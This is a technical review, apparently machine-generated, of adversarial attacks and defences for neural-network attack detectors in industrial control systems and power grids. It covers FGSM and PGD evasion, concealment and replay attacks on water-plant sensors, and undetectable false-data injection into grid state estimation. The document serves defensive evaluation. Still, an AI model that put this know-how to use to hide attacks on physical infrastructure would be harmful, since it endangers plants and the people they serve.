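# Adversarial training and input defences for sequence-model attack detectors in critical infrastructure, and how to measure what they gain

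## How neural networks detect attacks on industrial systems, and how small input changes mislead them

An industrial control system runs a physical process such as water treatment, power supply or chemical production. Sensors measure the process (tank levels, flows, pressures, acidity), and actuators, mainly pumps and valves, change it. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors and send commands to the actuators. A supervisory system collects data from all the PLCs and shows it to the operators. Control systems once ran on proprietary hardware in physically secure buildings. Many now use ordinary network technology and allow remote connections, which gives intruders a way in. An intruder who falsifies a level reading or sends a false pump command can overflow a tank or burst a pipe.

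An attack detector is software that checks the plant's data for signs of such interference and raises an alarm. Researchers have built many detectors from neural networks, because a network can learn how dozens of signals normally move together without anyone writing down the physics. However, someone who knows enough about the model can calculate small changes to its input that make a real attack pass as normal operation. Security researchers call this evasion. Hardening a detector against evasion, or judging a claim that somebody has done so, requires knowing how the detector turns data into an alarm.

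### What the detector reads

Most of the detectors discussed here take the plant's log as input. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes a few rows from a water treatment plant's log. At five seconds past ten, the first tank's level was 523.867 mm, its inlet valve was open and its main pump was on. Two seconds later, the level was 524.221 mm. A full row has 51 sensor and actuator values, and the plant records one row every second. Engineers usually rescale each column so that its lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

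Other detectors read network traffic. Their input is a row of summary figures for each connection, such as packet counts, packet lengths, bytes per second and the time between packets.

Software then cuts the stream into overlapping windows. If each window is 12 seconds long, the first covers seconds 1 to 12 and the next covers seconds 2 to 13. Each reading therefore appears in 12 windows, so altering one reading changes the input to 12 successive decisions. The right window length depends on the process. Jia and colleagues used 12 seconds for the treatment plant, while Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, used 18 hourly readings for a simulated water network with a daily cycle.

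Five test systems recur in this literature:

- SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working, scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its public dataset has seven days of normal operation and four days that contain 36 attacks.
- WADI (Water Distribution), from the same group, moves water from large tanks to consumer tanks on a changing pattern of demand. It has more than 120 signals, noisier than SWaT's.
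- BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) was a competition on a simulated water network with seven tanks and 43 variables, logged hourly.
- The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, which two engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993 as a test problem for control research.
- The IEEE bus systems are standard model power grids. A bus is a point where lines, generators and loads meet, and the number in a name such as "IEEE 118-bus" counts them.

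### From a window to an output

A recurrent network processes the window one row at a time and carries a summary forward. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM) the summary has two parts, a cell state C and a hidden state h:

C(t) = f(t) ⊙ C(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ G(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(C(t))

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network computes the candidate content G(t) from the current row and the previous hidden state. From the same inputs it computes three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the updated cell state passes into the hidden state h. After the last row, h summarises the whole window. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has a single state and two gates.

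A one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) slides short filters along the time axis. A filter of size three multiplies three consecutive rows by learned weights and adds up the products, so it responds to a local pattern, say a sudden step in flow, wherever in the window the step occurs. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, describe a variant called the temporal convolutional network (TCN). Its filters use only present and past rows, and they skip rows at a fixed interval d, the dilation:

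F(s) = f(0)·x(s) + f(1)·x(s−d) + … + f(k−1)·x(s−(k−1)d)

The output at time s is a weighted sum of k rows, with weights f(0) to f(k−1), so a layer with dilation d reaches back (k−1)d rows. The reaches of stacked layers add up. With k = 3, three layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 let each output draw on 15 rows. Six layers with dilations doubling from 1 to 32 cover 127 rows, or about two minutes of SWaT data. An LSTM has no fixed limit, but TCNs retained information for longer in tests by Bai and colleagues.

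### Labelled attacks or normal data only

In all of these designs a final layer converts the summary into an output, and the kind of output separates two families of detector.

A supervised classifier learns from windows labelled normal or attack. It outputs a probability of attack, or one probability for each type of attack. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018) point out in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that labelled attacks are hard to obtain, and that no labelled set covers attack types nobody has recorded yet.

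A normal-only detector learns from data recorded during ordinary operation, without labelled attacks. One type predicts the next row from the window. Another, the autoencoder, compresses the window through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. In both, the residual is the gap between the network's output and the actual reading, and a large residual indicates behaviour unlike the training data.

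Some signals are harder to predict than others, so Kravchik and Shabtai put the residuals on a common scale. If e is the absolute error for one signal, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that error, the score is z = |e − μ| / σ. The alarm sounds when the largest z across all signals stays above a threshold T for at least W seconds. The waiting time prevents alarms from the brief errors that occur whenever a pump switches on or off.

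Take a tank level with μ = 0.2 mm, σ = 0.1 mm, T = 3 and W = 3 seconds (all numbers invented):

| Second | Predicted (mm) | Reported (mm) | Error e | z | Running sum SH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524.1 | 524.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 524.3 | 524.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 524.4 | 523.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 524.3 | 523.6 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 524.2 | 523.4 | 0.8 | 6 | 2.0 |

The score crosses the threshold in second 3 and stays there, so the alarm sounds in second 5.

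The last column belongs to the other common rule, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up signed errors over time. In the form that Jia and colleagues use, d(t) is the predicted value minus the reported one, c is a small allowance for ordinary error, and

SH(t) = max(0, SH(t−1) + d(t) − c)

SL(t) = min(0, SL(t−1) + d(t) + c)

The two sums accumulate errors in opposite directions. The detector raises an alarm when SH rises above an upper limit or SL falls below a lower one. With c = 0.1 and an upper limit of 1.0, it raises an alarm in second 4 of the example. CUSUM is most useful against slow manipulation. A steady gap of 0.25 mm keeps z at 0.5 and never triggers the first rule, but it adds 0.15 to SH every second, so SH passes the limit in the seventh second.

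Recall is the share of attack windows that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows that it flags. Changing the threshold to raise recall usually raises the false-alarm rate too. Suppose 120 windows out of 1,000 fall within attacks, roughly the proportion of attack records in SWaT. A detector that flags 96 of them, along with 44 of the 880 normal windows, has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all windows it classifies correctly, is 93.2%. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of detection, because a detector that never raises an alarm would still score 88%.

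### Calculating a small change

In the table above, suppose somebody adds 0.4 mm to each reported level from second 3 onwards. The errors shrink to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 mm, z never exceeds 2, and SH ends at 0.8. Neither rule raises an alarm, and the water in the tank is exactly where it was. (The example holds the predictions fixed. In a real detector the altered readings also enter the next window and shift the next prediction.)

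An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input x, calculated to make the model's output wrong without changing any input value by more than a limit ε, the attack budget. This definition does not specify the units of ε or whether the plant's physics and the attacker's access allow the change. The calculation makes the change dangerous, because random noise of the same size pushes the output up through some inputs and down through others, and mostly cancels out.

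Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The original input is x, the altered input is x′, and y is the true label. θ stands for the model's trained weights, which stay fixed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so each value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

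One step by hand shows the effect. A toy classifier has three inputs on a 0-to-1 scale and the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − 1.8

and it reports an attack when s is above zero. During a real attack the inputs are (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), so s = 1.8 − 1.0 + 1.6 − 1.8 = 0.6 and the alarm sounds. The true label is "attack", so the loss rises as s falls, and the gradient signs are the opposite of the weights' signs: (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1 the altered inputs are (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). Now s = 1.5 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.3, and the alarm is gone.

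The score fell by 0.9, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why small input changes mislead neural networks. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score can move by εmn, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. A 100-second window of 51 signals has 5,100 inputs. Even with an average weight size of 0.01, an ε of 0.01 can move the score by 0.51.

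For a linear score FGSM is the worst possible perturbation within the budget. For a neural network it is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the stronger test, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

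xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The index k counts steps, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. If a value has moved more than ε from the original x, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. PGD would finish where FGSM did on the toy score, but on a network it usually finds a more damaging input. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They argue from this that a model that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Their evidence comes from images, though, and windows of sensor data add a complication described below.

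### Missed attacks and induced false alarms

Both formulas raise L, and whether that hides an attack depends on what L measures. In the toy classifier it was the loss for the true label "attack", so raising it silenced the alarm. For a normal-only detector L is usually the prediction error itself, and raising that makes a normal window look anomalous. To hide an attack the error has to fall, and Jia and colleagues accordingly change the sign:

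x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

PGD needs the same change in front of α. Running unmodified FGSM against a detector trained only on normal data measures how easily the detector can be made to raise false alarms, not how easily attacks can evade it.

Attackers can also benefit from causing false alarms, since operators who receive enough of them stop trusting the detector. Missed attacks and false alarms need to be counted separately. Jia and colleagues caused both at once by subtracting the perturbation from attack records and adding it to normal ones. With a 1% change to the sensor values, the accuracy of their LSTM detector fell from 89.4% to 52.4% on SWaT and from 71.4% to 52.9% on WADI. On SWaT, recall fell from 0.86 to 0.53, so the detector missed many attacks. On WADI, recall fell only from 0.70 to 0.65, and most of the lost accuracy came from extra false alarms.

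### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, so they assume a white-box attacker. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the list of input signals, the type of model with its loss function, and the learned weights. A white-box attacker knows all four, a black-box attacker has no specific knowledge of any, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on it, and apply that perturbation to the real detector. This transfer attack works to the extent that the two models make similar mistakes. Defenders normally test their own detector against a white-box attacker, because that is the hardest test and the model may not stay secret.

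### Two measurements of undefended detectors

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of attacks on an LSTM detector, now mainly of historical interest, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*. They used SWaT recordings and a detector trained only on normal data, which read 100-step windows and summed its residuals over 10 steps. They assumed a strong attacker who knew the detector completely, had an accurate model of the plant, and controlled what some of the sensors sent to the detector.

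The recordings contain 34 attacks, counting each of the two back-to-back pairs as one. When the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors, it caught 24 of the attacks, and falsified data hid 23 of those 24. When it monitored 26 signals, including pumps and valves, it caught 29, and 27 of these could be hidden. Hiding an attack took falsified data from an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors, or 3.74 of the 26 signals. In one case, an attack had triggered alarms on four sensors, and altering the data from just one silenced all four. These results can't be converted into a value of ε, because Zizzo and colleagues limited the number of sensors altered but not the size of the changes, which were large enough to see on a plot.

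They also found that a step along the correct gradient sometimes made the alarm stronger, because a predicting detector compares its forecast with a reading that the attacker is also altering, so each adjustment can change both. An optimiser that searched for a suitable step size each time coped with this. A simpler test with fixed steps might have failed, making the detector look robust when it was not. Most of the falsified data that fooled the detector also fooled a freshly trained copy, with 18 of 23 attacks still succeeding on continuous data and 15 of 27 on mixed data.

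Kravchik and Shabtai reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019, on the same plant, with a weaker attacker. They assumed that the falsified readings went to both the PLC and the detector, so the readings had to sustain the physical attack while looking normal. They managed this for a model of one sensor, but when they added a second signal, the optimisation undid the physical effect. With changes capped at 0.05, every attempt failed. They tested only on recorded attacks and did not confirm the physical effect on a live plant. Still, the contrast suggests that the attacker's success depends heavily on being able to send the detector and the PLC different readings.

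Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained classifiers on 1.2 million connections from a network of smart devices, sorted into normal traffic and 11 kinds of attack. They ran white-box FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks against the undefended models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Budget ε | CNN, FGSM | LSTM, FGSM | CNN, PGD | LSTM, PGD |
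|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 68.6 |
| 0.05 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 45.3 | 49.0 |
| 0.1 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 28.7 | 29.6 |

At ε = 0.1, the CNN and the LSTM both keep about 50% accuracy under FGSM but about 29% under PGD, so the one-step FGSM test badly understates the damage. Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN, which is clearly ahead at the smallest ε, but the LSTM is slightly ahead at the other two values.

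The numbers need careful interpretation as evidence about sequence models. The model labelled CNN consists of six fully connected layers with no convolution, and the LSTM receives each connection as a single time step, so neither takes a window as input in the sense used here. The inputs are in standard deviations, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range. The changes were unconstrained edits to the features, with no check that real traffic could carry them. The 29% is accuracy across 12 classes, not recall. It counts mistaking one kind of scan for another as an error, even though an alarm would still sound, and it includes errors on normal traffic, which was among the worst affected classes.

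One result in the same study does look like plain evasion. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and has no gradients for FGSM to use, was 99.98% accurate on clean data. Its accuracy fell to 26.8% under FGSM perturbations computed on the CNN at ε = 0.01. Normal traffic makes up 26.9% of the test set, so the forest was probably labelling almost everything as normal.

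## Stating what the attacker can change, and by how much

A recall figure measured under attack applies only to the kind of attacker that the evaluator assumed. On the SWaT plant, Zizzo and colleagues hid nearly every attack while Kravchik and Shabtai hid very few, probably because they gave their attackers different access. A threat model is the written list of such assumptions. For a detector that reads a water plant's log it might look like this (all entries invented):

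| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Signals the attacker can read | All 51 |
| Signals the attacker can change | The five that pass through the first PLC |
| Where the change happens | Between the PLC and the supervisory system |
| Size of the change | Tank level ±12 mm, pump and valve states unchanged |
| Speed and duration | At most 0.5 mm per second, for up to 30 minutes |
| Knowledge of the detector | Weights, threshold and waiting time |
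| Knowledge of the plant | Two weeks of normal data, no control code |
| Error the attacker wants | Attack windows scored as normal |

It also helps to list what the attacker cannot change. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) gives the attacker white-box access and control of a declared subset of the data sources, within a budget. The other sources, the true state of the system, the model's parameters and the alarm threshold stay fixed.

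### The units of ε

The attack budget ε is a bare number until the evaluator states how the software scales the inputs. Take a level sensor whose readings span 1,100 mm, with a standard deviation of 120 mm (an invented example). The same label, ε = 0.1, can mean any of the following:

| Scaling convention | Largest change at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Min-max scaling, lowest value 0 and highest 1 | 110 mm |
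| Min-max scaling, lowest value −1 and highest 1 | 55 mm |
| Share of the current reading, here 524 mm | 52 mm |
| Standardisation over the training data | 12 mm |
| Standardisation within one quiet window (standard deviation 2 mm) | 0.2 mm |

For the same numerical budget, min-max scaling to the range 0 to 1 allows the attacker changes about nine times as large as standardisation over the training data does. No single factor converts between the two for a whole plant, because the ratio of range to standard deviation differs from signal to signal. Min-max scaling also depends on extreme values, so one faulty reading that doubles the range in the training data doubles the change the attacker is allowed.

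Raj and colleagues measured ε in standard deviations and Jia and colleagues used min-max scaling, so their results should not be plotted on the same axis. Jia and colleagues describe their 10% noise as a percentage of the original value, but their formula adds 0.1 to a value already scaled to between 0 and 1. On the example sensor, the noise is either 52 mm or 110 mm, depending on which is correct.

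Two other papers define ε in more unusual ways. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) multiplies ε by the variance of the input. Variance has squared units, so on raw readings the budget would depend on the choice of unit. With ε = 0.1, the example sensor would get a budget of 1,440 mm if the plant logs in millimetres and 1.44 mm if it logs in metres. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), the meaning of ε depends on the test. It can be the size of random noise relative to the signal's amplitude, the slope of a slow drift, a percentage change in amplitude or the percentage of missing readings.

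Standardisation within each window causes a different kind of error. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested a 1D-CNN that helps to align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The software subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every genuine window reaches the network with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perturbation added after this step usually changes the mean or standard deviation, creating an input that no real signal could have produced. A constant offset added to the raw signal has no effect, because the normalisation removes it. Fink and colleagues therefore treat the normalisation as part of the model under attack and set a separate budget for each raw signal. Evaluators of plant detectors can do the same, and give each budget in millimetres,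 bar or litres per second next to the scaled ε.

### Speed, duration and overlapping windows

Limiting only the size of each change still allows implausible signals. FGSM moves each reading up or down by the full budget, so a falsified tank level can be 12 mm too high in one second and 12 mm too low in the next. In the SWaT log quoted earlier, the real level moved by about 0.35 mm in two seconds. An operator looking at a plot would notice such jumps, and a simple rate-of-change alarm would detect them.

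Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, sets separate limits on the magnitude, rate and duration of the attacker's changes. He takes the limits for each signal from engineering documents where these exist and from recorded data otherwise. On a simulated chemical process, the highest permitted rate of change ranged across signals from 0.053 to 275.67 units per second, a factor of 5,201, because the signals include flows, pressures, concentrations and percentages. A single limit for all signals would be far too loose for some or far too tight for others.

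Blakely also grades the attacks by severity. The mildest keep the signal in its normal range, the next take it beyond past observations but within the limits, and the most severe push it to the limits or past them. Detectors matter most against the second grade, because those values are clearly unusual but do not trigger an ordinary limit alarm. A signal within the limits may still be one the plant could not physically produce. Blakely's disturbances are also preset patterns, not optimised against any detector, so detecting them well is only weak evidence of resistance to evasion.

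Overlapping windows share readings, so the attacker must also change a shared reading by the same amount in every window, a constraint evaluators often overlook. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that an attack computed window by window will generally change the same reading differently in each window. Nobody could carry out such an attack, because the plant transmits only one value for each reading. They instead combine the gradients for each reading across all the windows that contain it, then apply a single change. They worked on forecasting models, but detectors with overlapping windows have the same problem. A test that perturbs every window independently gives the attacker too much freedom and makes the detector look weaker than it is.

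*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on network-based detectors that changes the arrival times of observations but not their values. No choice of ε covers this, so the threat model has to state whether the attacker can change timing.

### Attackers who control only some of the sensors

A plant usually has several PLCs, sometimes kilometres apart. An intruder who takes over one of them can falsify only the readings that pass through it, but may be able to read all the others by wiretapping the central network. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) measured how much such limits matter. Their main target was an autoencoder trained on normal data, and the attacker sat between the PLCs and the supervisory system.

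They compared three attackers. A replay attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. A white-box attacker adjusts the readings step by step, guided by the detector's error, and keeps each one within its normal range. A black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data to make anomalous readings look ordinary. The table shows the detector's recall.

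| Attacker | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one PLC | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

On WADI, replay works almost perfectly when the attacker can replay every sensor, but hardly at all when limited to one PLC, because the replayed readings no longer agree with the live ones. The choice of sensors matters as well as their number. In another set of runs on BATADAL, partial replay raised recall above 0.60 until it covered 40 of the 43 signals.

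The white-box attacker loses much less. On WADI, changing 4 of the 82 sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12, so a defender can't assume that protecting most sensors protects the detector. Restricting what the attacker can read helps the defender only a little. When the black-box attacker could see just the one PLC's signals, recall rose to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

Erba and colleagues also required the attacker to produce each falsified reading in real time, without knowing later readings. Tests on recorded data can easily break this condition because the attack algorithm has access to the whole recording. They limit the number of sensors altered but require only that each altered reading stay within the sensor's normal range, so their results cannot go on a robustness curve against ε. A full threat model includes both the number of sensors altered and the size of the changes.

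### Changes that end the attack

An evasion counts only if the physical attack is still under way after the change, so that the altered window still deserves the label "attack". This requirement is called label preservation.

Whether a false reading changes the physical process depends largely on where the attacker inserts it. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes two attack points. A false reading inserted between a sensor and its controller changes what the controller does, and so changes the process. One inserted between the controller and the detector affects only what the detector and the operators see.

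Suppose a PLC switches a pump off when the tank level is 250 mm or lower. The true level has fallen to 240 mm, and an attacker reports 300 mm to keep the pump running. The detector flags this, so the evaluator runs an evasion algorithm with a budget of 110 mm, which lowers the reported level to 190 mm. The detector now scores the window as normal, and the test software records a successful evasion. But if the PLC receives the same 190 mm, it switches the pump off, which ends the attack. With a budget of 12 mm, the reported level stays between 288 and 312 mm, so the pump keeps running and any evasion is genuine. Both budgets are labelled ε = 0.1 on the level sensor described earlier.

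Network traffic has the same problem. If an attacker slows a flood of packets to a normal rate, the traffic looks normal because it is no longer a flood.

Evaluators who work from recordings cannot check the effect of a change on a live plant. Jia and colleagues recalculated the labels after adding noise, using the operators' limits. For example, a level above 1,100 mm in SWaT's first tank counts as an attack. They warn that too much noise, or a change to the wrong actuator, can alter the true label. But their method applies the limits to the altered readings, so noise alone can push a reading over a limit and turn a normal record into an "attack", which counts as a correct detection if the detector flags it. They suspect this happened in their results, where recall was higher with 10% sensor noise (0.58) than with 1% (0.53).

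A safer option is to let the attacker change only the data passing between the controller and the detector, and to keep the original labels. If the false readings also reach the controller, the evaluator needs a simulator to confirm that the damage still occurs.

### Feasible changes and rule checkers

Most published attacks use feature-space perturbations, which edit the detector's input values freely. Feasible perturbations include only the edits that the physical process and the attacker's access allow. A detector that withstands a strong attack with free edits should also withstand feasible ones within the same budget, but a detector that fails may be failing on inputs that nobody could produce.

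Pumps and valves are the simplest case. On a 0-to-1 scale, subtracting 0.1 from a running pump's state gives 0.9, which never appears in a log. Jia and colleagues gave pumps a budget of 1 and valves a budget of 0.5, enough to move each to another permitted state. Erba and colleagues rounded each state to the nearest permitted value and set a pump's speed to zero whenever the pump was off.

Many plants also have rule checkers, which test known relations between signals. SWaT has 23 such rules. One requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level reaches 500 mm or lower. Jia and colleagues found that these rules caught 88.12% of the perturbed inputs they had built against the neural detector alone. Of the inputs caught, 71.28% had broken a single rule about two pumps.

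The next test used an attacker who tries to satisfy the rules. This attacker cannot see them but learns whether a given input passes. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, kept the altered sensor values and searched for pump and valve states that the checkers would accept. The resulting inputs passed the rules and cut the detector's accuracy to 39.56%, compared with 89.40% on clean data. The attacker who ignored the rules had cut accuracy to 28.84% when no checkers were running, so satisfying the rules weakened the attack by about 11 percentage points.

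That 39.56% is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because recall fell only from 0.86 on clean data to 0.76, while precision, the share of alarms that correspond to real attacks, fell from 0.96 to 0.14. About six out of seven alarms were false. The attack mostly caused false alarms and hid comparatively few real attacks.

Evaluators can also apply feasibility constraints too strictly. Erba and Tippenhauer fed physically implausible signals to four published detectors, none of them based on deep learning, and three were vulnerable. Even replacing a live reading with a constant value could reduce recall to zero. Evaluators should therefore exclude a physically implausible signal from a test only if the attacker could not send it or another check running in the plant would catch it.

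### False data that satisfies the grid equations

In power grids, an attacker can satisfy the physical constraint exactly. A control centre has more meter readings than unknowns, and uses them to estimate the state of the grid, chiefly the voltage angle at each bus. In the simplified linear version, known as the DC model,

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the true state and e is meter noise. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine the matrix H. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW and W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. A large residual indicates bad data.

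Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test cannot detect an injection of the form a = Hc, whatever error c the attacker chooses. Multiplying out K shows that KH is the identity matrix, and the rest takes two lines:

x̂ₐ = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − Hx̂ₐ = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c and the residual does not change. Suppose, for example, that two equally accurate meters on the same line read 10.1 and 9.9. The estimate is 10.0 and the residuals are ±0.1. Adding 2 to the first meter alone makes the estimate 11.0 and the residuals ±1.1, which would trigger an alarm. Adding 2 to both makes the estimate 12.0, and the residuals are still ±0.1.

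To do this, the attacker needs the current H, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only in the control centre. The attacker also has to alter several meters consistently, though not always many. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of the IEEE 300-bus system, shifting one chosen state variable by a specific amount required altering 10 of the 1,122 meters in most cases. The proof covers only the linear DC model. An injection built from that model may leave a visible residual under the nonlinear AC equations, which describe a real grid more accurately.

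Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested how well a trained detector detects such injections. They simulated the IEEE 14-bus system under the DC model and trained a random forest on three kinds of attack. Its inputs were features of the network traffic, the residuals, or both. The table gives the recall for each attack and, in the last column, the false-alarm rate.

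| Input to the detector | Disrupted message traffic | Naively falsified values | a = Hc | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.9% |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 6.2% |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 6.2% |

A detector that raised alarms at random 6% of the time would also catch 6% of the attacks, so a recall of 0.06 to 0.07 means that the forest had learned nothing useful about a = Hc. The residual is the same with and without the injection, and the traffic features do not include the falsified values. No function of these inputs can separate the two cases, so a larger model or adversarial training would not help.

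Hoque and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the grid. Partial knowledge made the attack easiest to detect, because the attacker injected large changes that did not fit together. Only full knowledge brought the residual back to the level of meter noise. An evaluator who tests just one intermediate level of knowledge could therefore conclude that the detector is safe.

The limit applies only to the residual and the traffic features. The injection shifts the estimated state by c, so it can still be detected from the measurements or the estimates. Hoque and colleagues trained another forest directly on the measurements, and it separated ordinary a = Hc injections from normal data well, although an attacker could still search for injections that it missed. They also built a test that checks whether the estimated states fit the usual load patterns, and ran it under the AC equations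 against injections designed for those equations. When the injection grew by only 0.02 degrees per step, this test detected it in all 50 trials on the 14-bus system and in 48% of trials on the 118-bus system.

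## Building an undefended baseline that deserves comparison

The gain from a defence is the defended model's score minus the undefended model's score. The undefended model's recall on unperturbed data is also where its robustness curve starts. If that model is badly trained, almost any change to it looks like a defence. Suppose an undefended detector that stopped training too early catches 40% of perturbed attack windows, while the defended version, trained twice as long on perturbed data, catches 55% (numbers invented). The extra 15 points could come from the perturbed data or from the longer training.

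A baseline's score can also be too high. A detector trained on near-copies of its test windows gets a score it will never reach in a plant. Subtracting the baseline's score from the defended detector's does not remove this error, because leaked data helps some models more than others.

The remedy is to split the recording by time, choose every setting on validation data, set the alarm threshold on normal data that no earlier step has used, and repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. For a normal-only detector on SWaT, the split could look like this:

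| Part of the recording | Use |
|---|---|
| Normal days 1 to 5 | Fit the scaling and train the network |
| Normal day 6 | Choose the window length and network size, and decide when to stop training |
| Normal day 7 | Set the threshold |
| Attack days | Test |

A supervised classifier also trains on attacks, so its split has to fall within the attack days, at a quiet moment between two attacks.

### Near-copies of the test data

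If windows are L readings long and each starts s readings after the last, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their readings. With a new window every second, that is 92% for 12-second windows and 99% for 100-second windows. If the software shuffles the windows before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every test window has a neighbour in the training set that differs by one reading at each end, and a model can score well by memorising that neighbour.

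*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured how much the precision of sensor-data classifiers under a shuffled split depends on this overlap. Raising the step s from 2 readings to 20 lowered precision by a median of 0.042, and raising it to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Larger steps also leave fewer windows to train on, which accounts for some of the loss.

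*ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, makes the step equal to the window length, so no record appears in two windows. But neighbouring windows from a slow process will still look alike. It is safer to split the recording first, make the windows within each part, and leave a gap between the parts.

Hoque and colleagues scored the same detector under four splits of the same data, 1,529 half-second windows of power-grid measurements and network traffic. The detector was a random forest, not a neural network, and it had to tell normal operation from five kinds of attack. They used macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R.

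| Division of the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, five folds | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Five unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 ± 0.06 |
| Rolling origin | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| First 75% for training, last 25% for testing | 0.80 |

In the rolling-origin test, the model trains on everything before a cut-off and is tested on the next 15% of the recording. The cut-off then moves later, eight times in all. Splitting the recording into unbroken blocks removes most of the near-copies and lowers the score by only 0.03. Hoque and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to drift, meaning that the data change over time and include conditions absent from the training data. Scores generally fell at later cut-offs, despite the additional training data. The 0.80 comes from a single split with 381 test windows, so the rolling-origin average is the better headline figure, with the worst block's score (0.77)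 quoted beside it.

They also compared five kinds of model. The one closest to a sequence-model detector was a time-delay network, which reads the current window and the four before it. It had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, but fell furthest under rolling-origin testing, to 0.87. Gradient-boosted trees fell only from 0.95 to 0.89, finishing ahead of the network. Two consecutive inputs to the time-delay network share four of their five windows, so shuffling puts much closer copies of its test inputs in the training data, where it can memorise them. Comparing an LSTM with a simpler detector on shuffled windows would probably favour the LSTM for the same reason.

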